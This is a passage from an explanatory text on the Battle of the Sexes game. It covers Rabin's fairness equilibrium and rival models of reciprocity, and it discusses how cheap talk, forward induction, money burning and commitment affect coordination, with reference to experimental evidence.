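
Rabin notes an argument by Van Kolpin that ordinary game theory could handle such situations if players chose their beliefs as part of their strategy. Baumann and Baumann point out that adding beliefs to the available actions is not enough, because players could then change their beliefs whenever they considered a different action. In a fairness equilibrium, Ann compares her actions while holding her beliefs about Bob fixed.

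### Small and large stakes

Rabin calls an outcome *mutual-min* if each player minimises the other's payoff, given what the other does. Both outcomes where the players are apart are mutual-min, and both where they meet are *mutual-max*, meaning that each player maximises the other's payoff, given what the other does.

A Nash equilibrium that is either mutual-max or mutual-min is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, because each player's self-interest and feelings favour the same action. For other outcomes, the stakes matter:

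- **When the stakes are small enough,** the fairness equilibria are roughly the mutual-max and mutual-min outcomes, whether or not they are Nash equilibria.
- **When the stakes are large enough,** they are roughly the Nash equilibria.

If Ann and Bob don't randomise, all four cells of their table are therefore fairness equilibria when X is at most ½. When X is between ½ and 1, the cell where both concede is no longer a fairness equilibrium. When X is above 1, only the two cells where they meet are fairness equilibria.

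In Divide the Dollar, hostility helps sustain the equilibrium in which both players demand everything. This equilibrium is mutual-min, meaning that each player's demand minimizes the other's payoff, so it survives at any stakes. Ann gets no money whether or not she lets Bob have the dollar, but if she thinks he is deliberately leaving her with nothing, she strictly prefers to deny it to him. Demanding half is still as good for her as demanding everything, since both leave him with nothing.

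The *ultimatum game* illustrates Rabin's assumption about stakes. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rabin expects most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million. He admits that few researchers could afford to test this fully. The model doesn't specify how much money corresponds to X = 1, so we can't use it to predict the sum at which a real couple would stop resenting each other.

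### No guarantee of good feelings

Rabin also proves that every game has a fairness equilibrium in which neither player is kind to the other. In his model, being kind means giving up some of one's own payoff to help the other player. A player can therefore have a selfish reason to be unkind to someone kind, but never to be kind to someone unkind.

The proof assumes that kindness changes smoothly with the players' beliefs. Rabin's simple formula sometimes jumps, but similar formulas without jumps give the same results. Baumann and Baumann add that the equilibrium may require randomising. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no fairness equilibrium without it.

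The outcomes where Ann and Bob meet satisfy the theorem without hostility, because each player's kindness there is zero. In some other games, hostility is unavoidable. When the stakes in a prisoner's dilemma are high enough, the only fairness equilibrium is for both players to defect and resent each other.

### What counts as unkind

Rabin's formula distinguishes a wrong guess from malice. If Bob goes to Stravinsky because he expects Ann there, his kindness is 0 and she has no reason to punish him. Suppose she is certain he will be there but puts only probability r on his expecting her at Bach. On average, conceding is then worth X − r to her, and insisting is still worth 0. At X = ½, she insists only if she thinks he is more likely than not to be hurting her on purpose.

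Bob's concessions don't count as favours in the formula, however often he makes them, because once he expects Ann at Bach, joining her is also best for him. Ann doesn't count as unkind for always getting her way either, since with Bob already at Bach she could only make things worse for him by leaving. Rabin's model therefore leaves out the resentment that comes from one person always giving way, which is probably how many real grudges begin.

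Baumann and Baumann find the same feature in another example, a farmer who leaves vegetables by the road and trusts people to pay. In Rabin's model, the farmer is kind only if running the stall costs him more than selling at the market. Otherwise, buyers have no kindness to repay, and honest payment is no longer an equilibrium.

The model also applies to a game in which both players are equally happy with either meeting place. Staying apart is still a fairness equilibrium when X is at most 1. These players have nothing to disagree about, and each is hostile only because the other is. The model shows that hostility can sustain itself once both players expect it, but not how it starts.

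Both players must be resentful for the miscoordination to continue. Rabin uses the same scale, X, for both, but the condition that X be at most 1 applies to each player separately. If the evening matters enough to Bob, he will join Ann no matter how badly he thinks of her.

A little unconditional goodwill also makes the equilibrium harder to sustain. In one of Rabin's variants, a player puts weight α on helping the other however the other behaves, and 1 − α on responding in kind. For Ann and Bob, this lowers the limit for both insisting from 1 to 1 − 2α. If α is ¼, the limit is ½, and if α is ½ or more, hostility can't keep them apart at any stakes.

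Rabin concedes that people are not realistically as bitter over losing a dollar as over losing a million, and suggests letting bitterness grow with the stakes, though more slowly than the payoffs. If it grew as 1 + √X, for example, both players insisting would remain an equilibrium until X reached about 2.6.

### Later models disagree

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's *A theory of sequential reciprocity* extends Rabin's approach to games in which players move in turn. It also measures kindness differently, which reverses the effect of stakes on Ann and Bob.

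In their model, an option is wasteful only if another would be at least as good for both players whatever the other player did, and sometimes better. Neither concert is wasteful, so when Ann is at Bach, the equitable payoff is halfway between 2X and 0, which is X. They measure kindness as the difference from this amount, without dividing by the range of possible payoffs. Conceding now counts as kind, because Bob's kindness is X if he joins her and −X if he stays away.

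A player's utility is their ordinary payoff plus Y times the product of the two players' kindnesses, where Y measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. If both insist, Ann's utility is YX², and conceding would give her X − YX². She insists if X is at least 1/(2Y), so hostility keeps the players apart only when the stakes are high.

Rabin's version seems more plausible on this point, since most people are less willing to take revenge when they must give up more to do it. Rabin cites a 1970 experiment that partly confirmed this. But in *Modelling Kindness* (2018), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger give several reasons to prefer their own definition. They also acknowledge a flaw that Isoni and Sugden found in it, and they propose a correction.

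In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) used a questionnaire to study how people judge kindness, and developed a model in which both outcomes and intentions matter. The model evaluates outcomes by comparing the two players' payoffs. When Ann and Bob are apart, both get 0, so by this measure neither has treated the other badly or given a reason for revenge.

The three approaches thus differ on when resentment could keep Ann and Bob apart, so using any one of them to explain a real couple's behaviour is risky without evidence about what the couple resent.

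### Do people stay apart out of resentment?

Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, tested how people respond to someone who insists. Two players divided 20,000 lire, worth about €10. If one insisted and the other conceded, the one who insisted got three-quarters and the other got one-quarter. If both conceded, they split the money equally, and if both insisted, they got nothing. A player with an insistent partner had the same choice as Ann, who could concede and get a smaller payoff or insist and leave them both with nothing.

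Ninety-four students in Bari said how they would respond to each choice their partner might make, and they could answer with a probability of insisting. When the partner insisted, 83% would concede always or more often than not, and 11% leaned towards insisting. Only 5% would respond in kind to both actions, insisting if their partner insisted and conceding if their partner conceded.

Resentment should have been at least as likely in this experiment as in the Battle of the Sexes, because the insistent player took a larger share of the money and could have offered an equal split by conceding. Neugebauer and colleagues note that people reject similarly unequal offers more often in the ultimatum game. They suggest that people demand less fairness when a fair choice is easy to exploit. Someone who conceded in their game risked getting only a quarter, whereas someone who offers half in an ultimatum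 game almost always keeps the other half.

The students were responding to choices their partner might make, which may not provoke much anger. In a small additional session, 11 people learned their partner's actual choice before responding. Of the five whose partner had insisted, two insisted in return, which is a higher proportion, but five people are too few for us to conclude much.

The experiments on focal points also give little support to the idea that resentment usually causes miscoordination. In the ten-cent version of Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's game, most players conceded, which hostile players would be unlikely to do. In repeated games with equal prizes, most pairs manage to take turns, so early failures to meet don't usually leave them too resentful to cooperate.

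Resentment may matter more when people disagree about what is fair. Romero and Zhang cite a 2012 study by Nikiforakis and colleagues in which groups contributed to a shared fund and some members earned higher returns than others. Retaliation was much more common when a group could not have both equal earnings and the highest total earnings. Resentment may also matter more for a couple who have argued for years about whose turn it is than for strangers in a laboratory.

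Two players who both insist on their own preference will fail to meet whether they resent each other or have guessed wrongly, so counting failed meetings can't separate the two causes. It would be more informative to ask players, before they choose, what they expect the other to do. A player who has guessed wrongly expects the other to concede, while a resentful player expects the other to insist and insists anyway. Experimenters could also ask players what they think the other expects of them.

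## Communication and other ways out

So far Ann and Bob have had to choose without talking. Suppose they can now send each other messages first. Economists call these messages *cheap talk* if they are not binding and do not affect the payoffs. Cheap talk can still help the players coordinate, and it works best when only one of them can speak.

### One speaker

Ann texts Bob that she is going to Bach, and he has no way to reply. If he believes her, he will go to Bach, and then she does best by going there too. If she were going to Stravinsky, she would want him there, so she would have no reason to send this text. Bob can therefore believe her, and they meet at Bach.

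Ann's text avoids a problem that makes promises less convincing in some other games. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, discuss the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each hunt a hare alone. In some versions, a hunter who has settled for a hare still gains if the other goes after the stag. Aumann objected in 1990 that a promise to hunt the stag then proves nothing, since a hunter would make it whichever animal he planned to hunt.

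The economist Charness uses the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's and points out that the meeting place depends on who speaks. Ann gets 2 if she speaks and 1 if Bob does. Even the listener does better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each player's expected payoff is 2/3.

But Bob can ignore Ann's texts, and if she knows he will, they are back in the silent game. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that such "babbling" equilibria always exist and that the usual ways of ruling out equilibria can't remove them. Those methods depend only on payoffs, which the messages don't directly affect. The case for believing Ann depends instead on the language she and Bob share, in which "I'm going to Bach" already has a meaning.

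### When both announce at once

The economist Joseph Farrell asked in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) what happens if both players announce their plans at the same moment. As Crawford describes the model, it works like this:

1. Each player names a concert.
2. If both name the same one, they go there.
3. If they name different concerts, they ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium.

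Farrell also assumed that nothing tells the players apart, so both must announce in the same way, at random if necessary. Let s be the probability that each names their own favourite. If Ann names Bach, she gets 2 when Bob names Bach too, and otherwise falls back on 2/3. If she names Stravinsky, she gets 1 when Bob names Stravinsky, and otherwise 2/3. The two announcements are equally good when

2(1 − s) + (2/3)s = s + (2/3)(1 − s),

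which gives s = 4/5. The announcements agree 32% of the time. Ann and Bob also meet in four-ninths of the remaining cases, by luck, so they meet 62% of the time in all and each expects 14/15, or about 0.93.

With more rounds of talk, the players stop as soon as they name the same concert, and otherwise try again. The odds for an earlier round come from the same equation, with 2/3 replaced by the payoff the players expect from the remaining rounds.

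| Rounds of announcements | Chance that each names their favourite in the first round | Chance of meeting | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| 1 | 80% | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 66.7% | 0.99998 |

The second round of talk adds little and the third almost nothing. When Ann and Bob can talk again later, they have less reason to give way now, so both hold out longer. Their average payoff can never exceed 1, because a player who offers to concede gets 1 if the other insists and has to keep talking otherwise. So even with unlimited rounds, they miss each other a third of the time. Flipping a shared coin to decide would give each of them an average of 1.5.

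Step 3 is a strong assumption. A real couple who had just named different concerts would probably say something like "you chose last time" instead of naming a concert again. Matthew Rabin dropped the assumption that players end up in equilibrium and derived limits on what they can expect from unlimited talk. Crawford describes these limits as a generalisation of Farrell's result.

### The 1989 experiment

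Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested one-way and two-way communication. If the players met, the one who preferred that meeting place got 600 points and the other got 200. If they missed each other, both got nothing. Participants played repeatedly, but their partners were anonymous and changed at random, so each game was close to a single encounter. In one treatment they couldn't communicate. In the others, either one player announced an intended action or both did at the same time, for one round or for three.

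With these payoffs, each player insists three-quarters of the time in the mixed equilibrium. The middle column of the table shows the results of Farrell's model for the same payoffs. The one-speaker result assumes that the listener believes the message.

| Who could announce | Predicted chance of meeting | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.5% | 41% or 48% |
| Both, one round | 49% | 55% |
| Both, three rounds | 50% | 63% |
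| One player | 100% | 95% |

Crawford puts the coordination rate without communication at 41%, while Ellingsen and Östling give 48%, averaged over several rounds. The lower figure may cover only the later rounds, which researchers usually prefer for testing equilibrium predictions. The choice of figure matters because 41% is close to the mixed equilibrium, while 48% is closer to what people would get by tossing coins.

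When one player could speak, the pair almost always met at the speaker's favourite. Crawford judges the results as a whole to be very close to predictions based on Farrell's work. That overstates the fit for three rounds of announcements, after which pairs met more than half the time. With these payoffs, the meeting rate in Farrell's model never exceeds 50%, however long the players talk. The participants evidently had some way of settling who would yield that is missing from the model. They could also stay silent, which Farrell's players can't. According to Ellingsen and Östling, 27% of players stayed silent when both could speak, compared with 5% when only one could.

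### Messages between players who think a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling use level-k reasoning, in which each player assumes that the other thinks one step less, to explain the advantage of a single speaker. They also assume that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

The simplest imagined speaker, at level 0, picks a concert at random and announces it truthfully, so a level-1 listener believes the message and follows it. A level-1 speaker thinks her listener ignores the message and chooses at random. Her favourite is then the better choice, so she announces it and goes there. A level-2 speaker does the same because she expects to be believed. Listeners at every level above 0 follow the message, so the pair always meets.

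If both speak at once, the levels behave differently:

- **Level 1** believes the other's announcement and plans to adapt to it. She doesn't yet know where she will go, so she announces a concert at random.
- **Level 2** expects to face someone who will adapt, so she announces her favourite and goes there whatever the other announces.
- **Level 3** expects someone who won't budge, so she announces that she will concede and does.

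When both players announce, players at different levels always meet, two level-1 players meet half the time, and two players at level 2 or two at level 3 never meet. If 70% of people are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, pairs meet 42% of the time when neither player announces, 67% when both do and 100% when only one does. These three cases ranked in the same order in the 1989 experiment. The comparison is only a rough test, because the model describes people's first attempt at a game and the participants made many attempts.

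Some players would still vote against talking. A level-3 Ann expects Bob to concede if they stay silent, which would give her 2. If a coin decides which of them speaks, she expects to get her favourite only half the time, for an average of 1.5. A level-2 Ann expects Bob to insist if they stay silent, which would leave her with 1, so she would rather let the coin decide who speaks.

### Later experiments

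Guerci (2026), in *GT Behaviour*, reports a small experiment with the same three-to-one payoff ratio. When 16 pairs first chose in silence, 75% of players insisted and 37.5% of pairs met, exactly the mixed-equilibrium rates. After the players in each pair exchanged signals and chose again, the meeting rate rose to 56% (nine pairs instead of six), an increase that could easily be due to chance. Of the 21 players who received a signal that the other would insist, 12 insisted anyway. Only 62.5% of all players did what they had signalled.

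People do better when they can write what they like. Agranov's *Communication in Games* describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2020) in which each player knew privately how much more they would gain from one meeting place than the other. Players exaggerated, but free-form messages still raised the meeting rate to 85% and almost doubled their payoffs. When the messages were restricted and the two players sent different ones, they most often met at the place preferred by whoever claimed to care more. Private information gave the players something to discuss besides who would give way. Agranov notes that most experiments on games like Ann and Bob's have only let players name an action, so it is unclear how much free conversation would help when both already know the payoffs.

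Letting only one player send a message doesn't always help much. In chicken, where each player either holds firm or yields, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) found that one-way messages raised the rate of reaching an equilibrium only from 48% to 53%. Talk can even reduce the players' payoffs in chicken. In an example from Ellingsen and Östling, a player who insists gets 3 while the one who yields gets 1, and both get 2.5 if both yield. An equilibrium gives the two an average of 2, so a message that reliably leads to one can leave them worse off than if both had yielded. Ann and Bob don't face this risk, because they get nothing when both yield.

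### Refusing a safe payoff

Ann may be able to reveal her plans to Bob without sending a message. Suppose she can take a safe payoff of 1.5 before the game and stay at home, which leaves Bob with nothing. Bob sees whether she takes it. If she refuses, the two choose concerts as usual.

| Ann's plan | If Bob would go to Bach | If Bob would go to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe payoff | 1.5 | 1.5 |
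| Refuse, then go to Bach | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse, then go to Stravinsky | 0 | 1 |

*Forward induction* means working out what a player intends to do next from what they have already given up. Here it goes as follows:

1. Refusing and then going to Stravinsky pays Ann at most 1. She could have had 1.5, so a sensible Ann never does this.
2. Bob sees her refuse and concludes that she is going to Bach.
3. He does best by joining her, for 1 instead of 0.
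4. Ann foresees all this. She refuses the 1.5 and gets 2.

The safe payoff has to be between 1 and 2. If it were below 1, Ann might refuse it hoping to meet at Stravinsky, so Bob would learn nothing definite from her refusal. If it were above 2, she would take it.

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, trace this kind of example to Eric van Damme and set out the main objection to it. Once Ann has refused the safe payoff, she and Bob face the same game as if it had never been offered. On one view of rational play, identical games should have identical solutions. If the couple's custom is to meet at Stravinsky, Ann expects 1 from going out, so she should take the safe 1.5. If she refuses it by mistake, both should still go to Stravinsky. These plans also form an equilibrium.

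Defenders of forward induction and objectors disagree about how Bob should interpret a refusal he didn't expect. Defenders take it as deliberate and look for a reason, while objectors allow Bob to treat it as a mistake. The payoffs don't show which reading is right. But if Ann usually knows what she is doing, it would be odd for Bob to prefer the explanation that she gave up half a point for nothing.

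Ann also has to trust Bob to follow the argument. Refusing the 1.5 makes sense only if she thinks there is at least a 75% chance that he will go to Bach. If she thinks he is equally likely to go to either concert, going out is worth 1 to her and she should take the 1.5.

### What people do with an outside option

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing the game. When the certain payoff was more than that player could get by conceding, the results fitted forward induction.

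But another treatment casts doubt on that explanation. Its certain payoff was so small that refusing it revealed nothing, since a player could still earn more by conceding to the other's preferred outcome. According to the summary in *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007), this option affected play in the same way. Cooper and colleagues concluded that their support for forward induction was limited. Offering an option to only one player makes that player different from the other, and this difference can itself create a focal point. People may have thought less about what a refusal implied than about whose turn it seemed to be to get their preferred outcome.

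Balkenborg and Nagel report a clearer failure of forward induction. In sessions with 154 students in Bonn in 1989 and 1990, two players could split 12 points either 9–3 or 6–6, and got nothing if their choices differed. In half of the games, chosen at random, player 1 could first take 7 points and leave player 2 with 4. Refusing 7 makes sense only for someone aiming at 9, so forward induction predicts a 9–3 split after a refusal, but the players almost never reached it.

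This game offered an equal split, which Ann and Bob don't have. Balkenborg and Nagel think fairness affected their results, partly because forward induction had done well in an experiment with a symmetric Battle of the Sexes. A player who gives up 7 points to push someone else down to 3 has to expect that person to cooperate.

### Burning money

Even without a safe payoff, Ann can apparently get the same result by threatening to harm herself, provided she can publicly burn something worth ½ before the two choose.

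1. If she burns it and then goes to Stravinsky, she ends up with at most ½. She could have guaranteed an average of 2/3 by burning nothing and rolling her die. Burning therefore makes sense only if she is going to Bach.
2. Bob understands this and joins her there, so burning gives her 2 − ½ = 1.5.
3. If she burns nothing and goes to Stravinsky, she gets at most 1, which is less than the 1.5 she could have had by burning. So when she burns nothing, Bob should again conclude that she is going to Bach.
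4. Bob goes to Bach either way, and Ann gets 2 without burning anything.

The argument works for any amount between 1/3 and 1. By this reasoning, Ann gets her favourite outcome just because she could have burned money, even though Bob sees that she burned none.

Most people will stop believing the argument at step 3. To learn anything from Ann's inaction, Bob must have worked out what burning would have meant, and must believe that she has worked it out too. If he hasn't considered that she could burn something, he learns nothing from her inaction. And if Bob also had something to burn, he could use the same reasoning in his own favour, but they can't both get their favourite outcome.

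### Moving first

It is much simpler for Ann to go to Bach early and let Bob see her there. He then gets a payoff of 1 if he joins her and 0 if he goes to Stravinsky alone, so he joins her. He might warn her beforehand that he will go to Stravinsky whatever she does, but once she is at Bach, he would do worse by carrying out the threat.

Ann gets 2 by moving first, and Bob gets 1. Both gain from her moving first if each would otherwise have randomised. If they would otherwise have met at Stravinsky, or tossed a coin to decide where to meet, she gains at his expense.

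The order of moves can matter in practice even when Bob can't see where Ann went. In theory it should make no difference, because he faces the same choice as when they move at the same time. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) discuss evidence that describing one player as the first mover works as a cue even when the other can't observe the move.

### Making a commitment

Ann can get the advantage of moving first without leaving the house if she makes it costly to change her mind. She could give a friend a deposit that she loses unless she goes to Bach. If the deposit is worth more than 1, Bach is better for her wherever Bob goes, because she would get 0 there alone but less than 0 at Stravinsky even with him. Bob then knows that she will go to Bach.

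A smaller deposit doesn't do this. If it is worth ½ and Ann is sure that Bob will be at Stravinsky, she will give up the deposit and join him for a net payoff of ½. A ticket she has already paid for and can't return doesn't change her choice either, since the money is gone whichever concert she attends. The ticket may still work as a signal, like burned money, but then its effect depends on how Bob interprets it.

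A commitment also works only if Bob learns of it before he chooses. If he goes to Stravinsky without having heard about the deposit, Ann has paid to commit herself to a concert she will attend alone.

### When both try to commit

Suppose Ann and Bob can each commit to their own favourite, but must decide simultaneously whether to do so. If only one commits, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium. If both commit, they are certain to end up apart, and neither can then give way.

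When nothing tells the players apart, each commits with probability c, where

2(1 − c) = c + (2/3)(1 − c).

This gives c = 4/7. Each player's expected payoff is 6/7, or about 0.86, and they meet 57% of the time. This is better than silence but worse than one round of cheap talk, which gives each player 0.93 and a 62% chance of meeting, because players who have both committed to insisting can't change their minds, as they could if they had only announced it. Commitment works better than talk when only one player can commit, since it doesn't require trust, but worse when both commit at once.

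Brandts and colleagues studied a similar contest between firms, with 108 participants in Barcelona. The market had room for only one of two firms. A firm earned 120 if it entered alone and 60 if it stayed out, and both earned nothing if both entered. Before deciding, a firm could pay 30, half of its entry cost, in advance. A firm that paid could still stay out, but it would lose the 30.

In one version only the established firm could pay in advance. Forward induction predicts that it will pay and then have the market to itself. It usually won the market, even when it hadn't paid.

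In the other version, the established firm could pay first, and the newcomer could see whether it had before deciding whether to pay too. Forward induction now implies that the established firm should give way if both pay. The established firm might have paid in the mistaken hope that the newcomer wouldn't, but a newcomer who pays after seeing that payment must intend to enter. In the experiment, however, the established firm ended up alone in the market three times as often as the newcomer. Advance payments did affect who entered, so the participants hadn't ignored them. But many seem to have believed that whoever moves first ought to win, and to have kept believing it through 25 rounds of play.

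### Who gets to go first

A message, a refusal or a deposit can settle where Ann and Bob meet only by settling who gives way. Whoever speaks or commits gets 2 and the other gets 1, so they have as much reason to compete over who does so as over which concert to attend. If both speak at once, they are back to simultaneous announcements and miss each other more than a third of the time.

Experimenters avoid this fight by choosing the speaker themselves. Agranov describes how speakers use the privilege in the *volunteer's dilemma*, where one member of a group has to do a costly job and everyone would rather someone else did it. In groups of three, one member could announce whether they would volunteer. Most of these speakers said they wouldn't, and one of the others usually volunteered instead. The groups got the job done more reliably, but the speaker got all the gain.

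Ann and Bob could toss a coin to decide who speaks. But if they can agree to that, they could use the coin to choose the concert and skip the message. They could also take turns speaking, if they expect to play often enough. Otherwise they need something outside the game to decide who goes first. For example, Ann might get home from work an hour earlier and so be the one who books the tickets. Bob may resent that she always books Bach, but he would do worse if they both went back to guessing.
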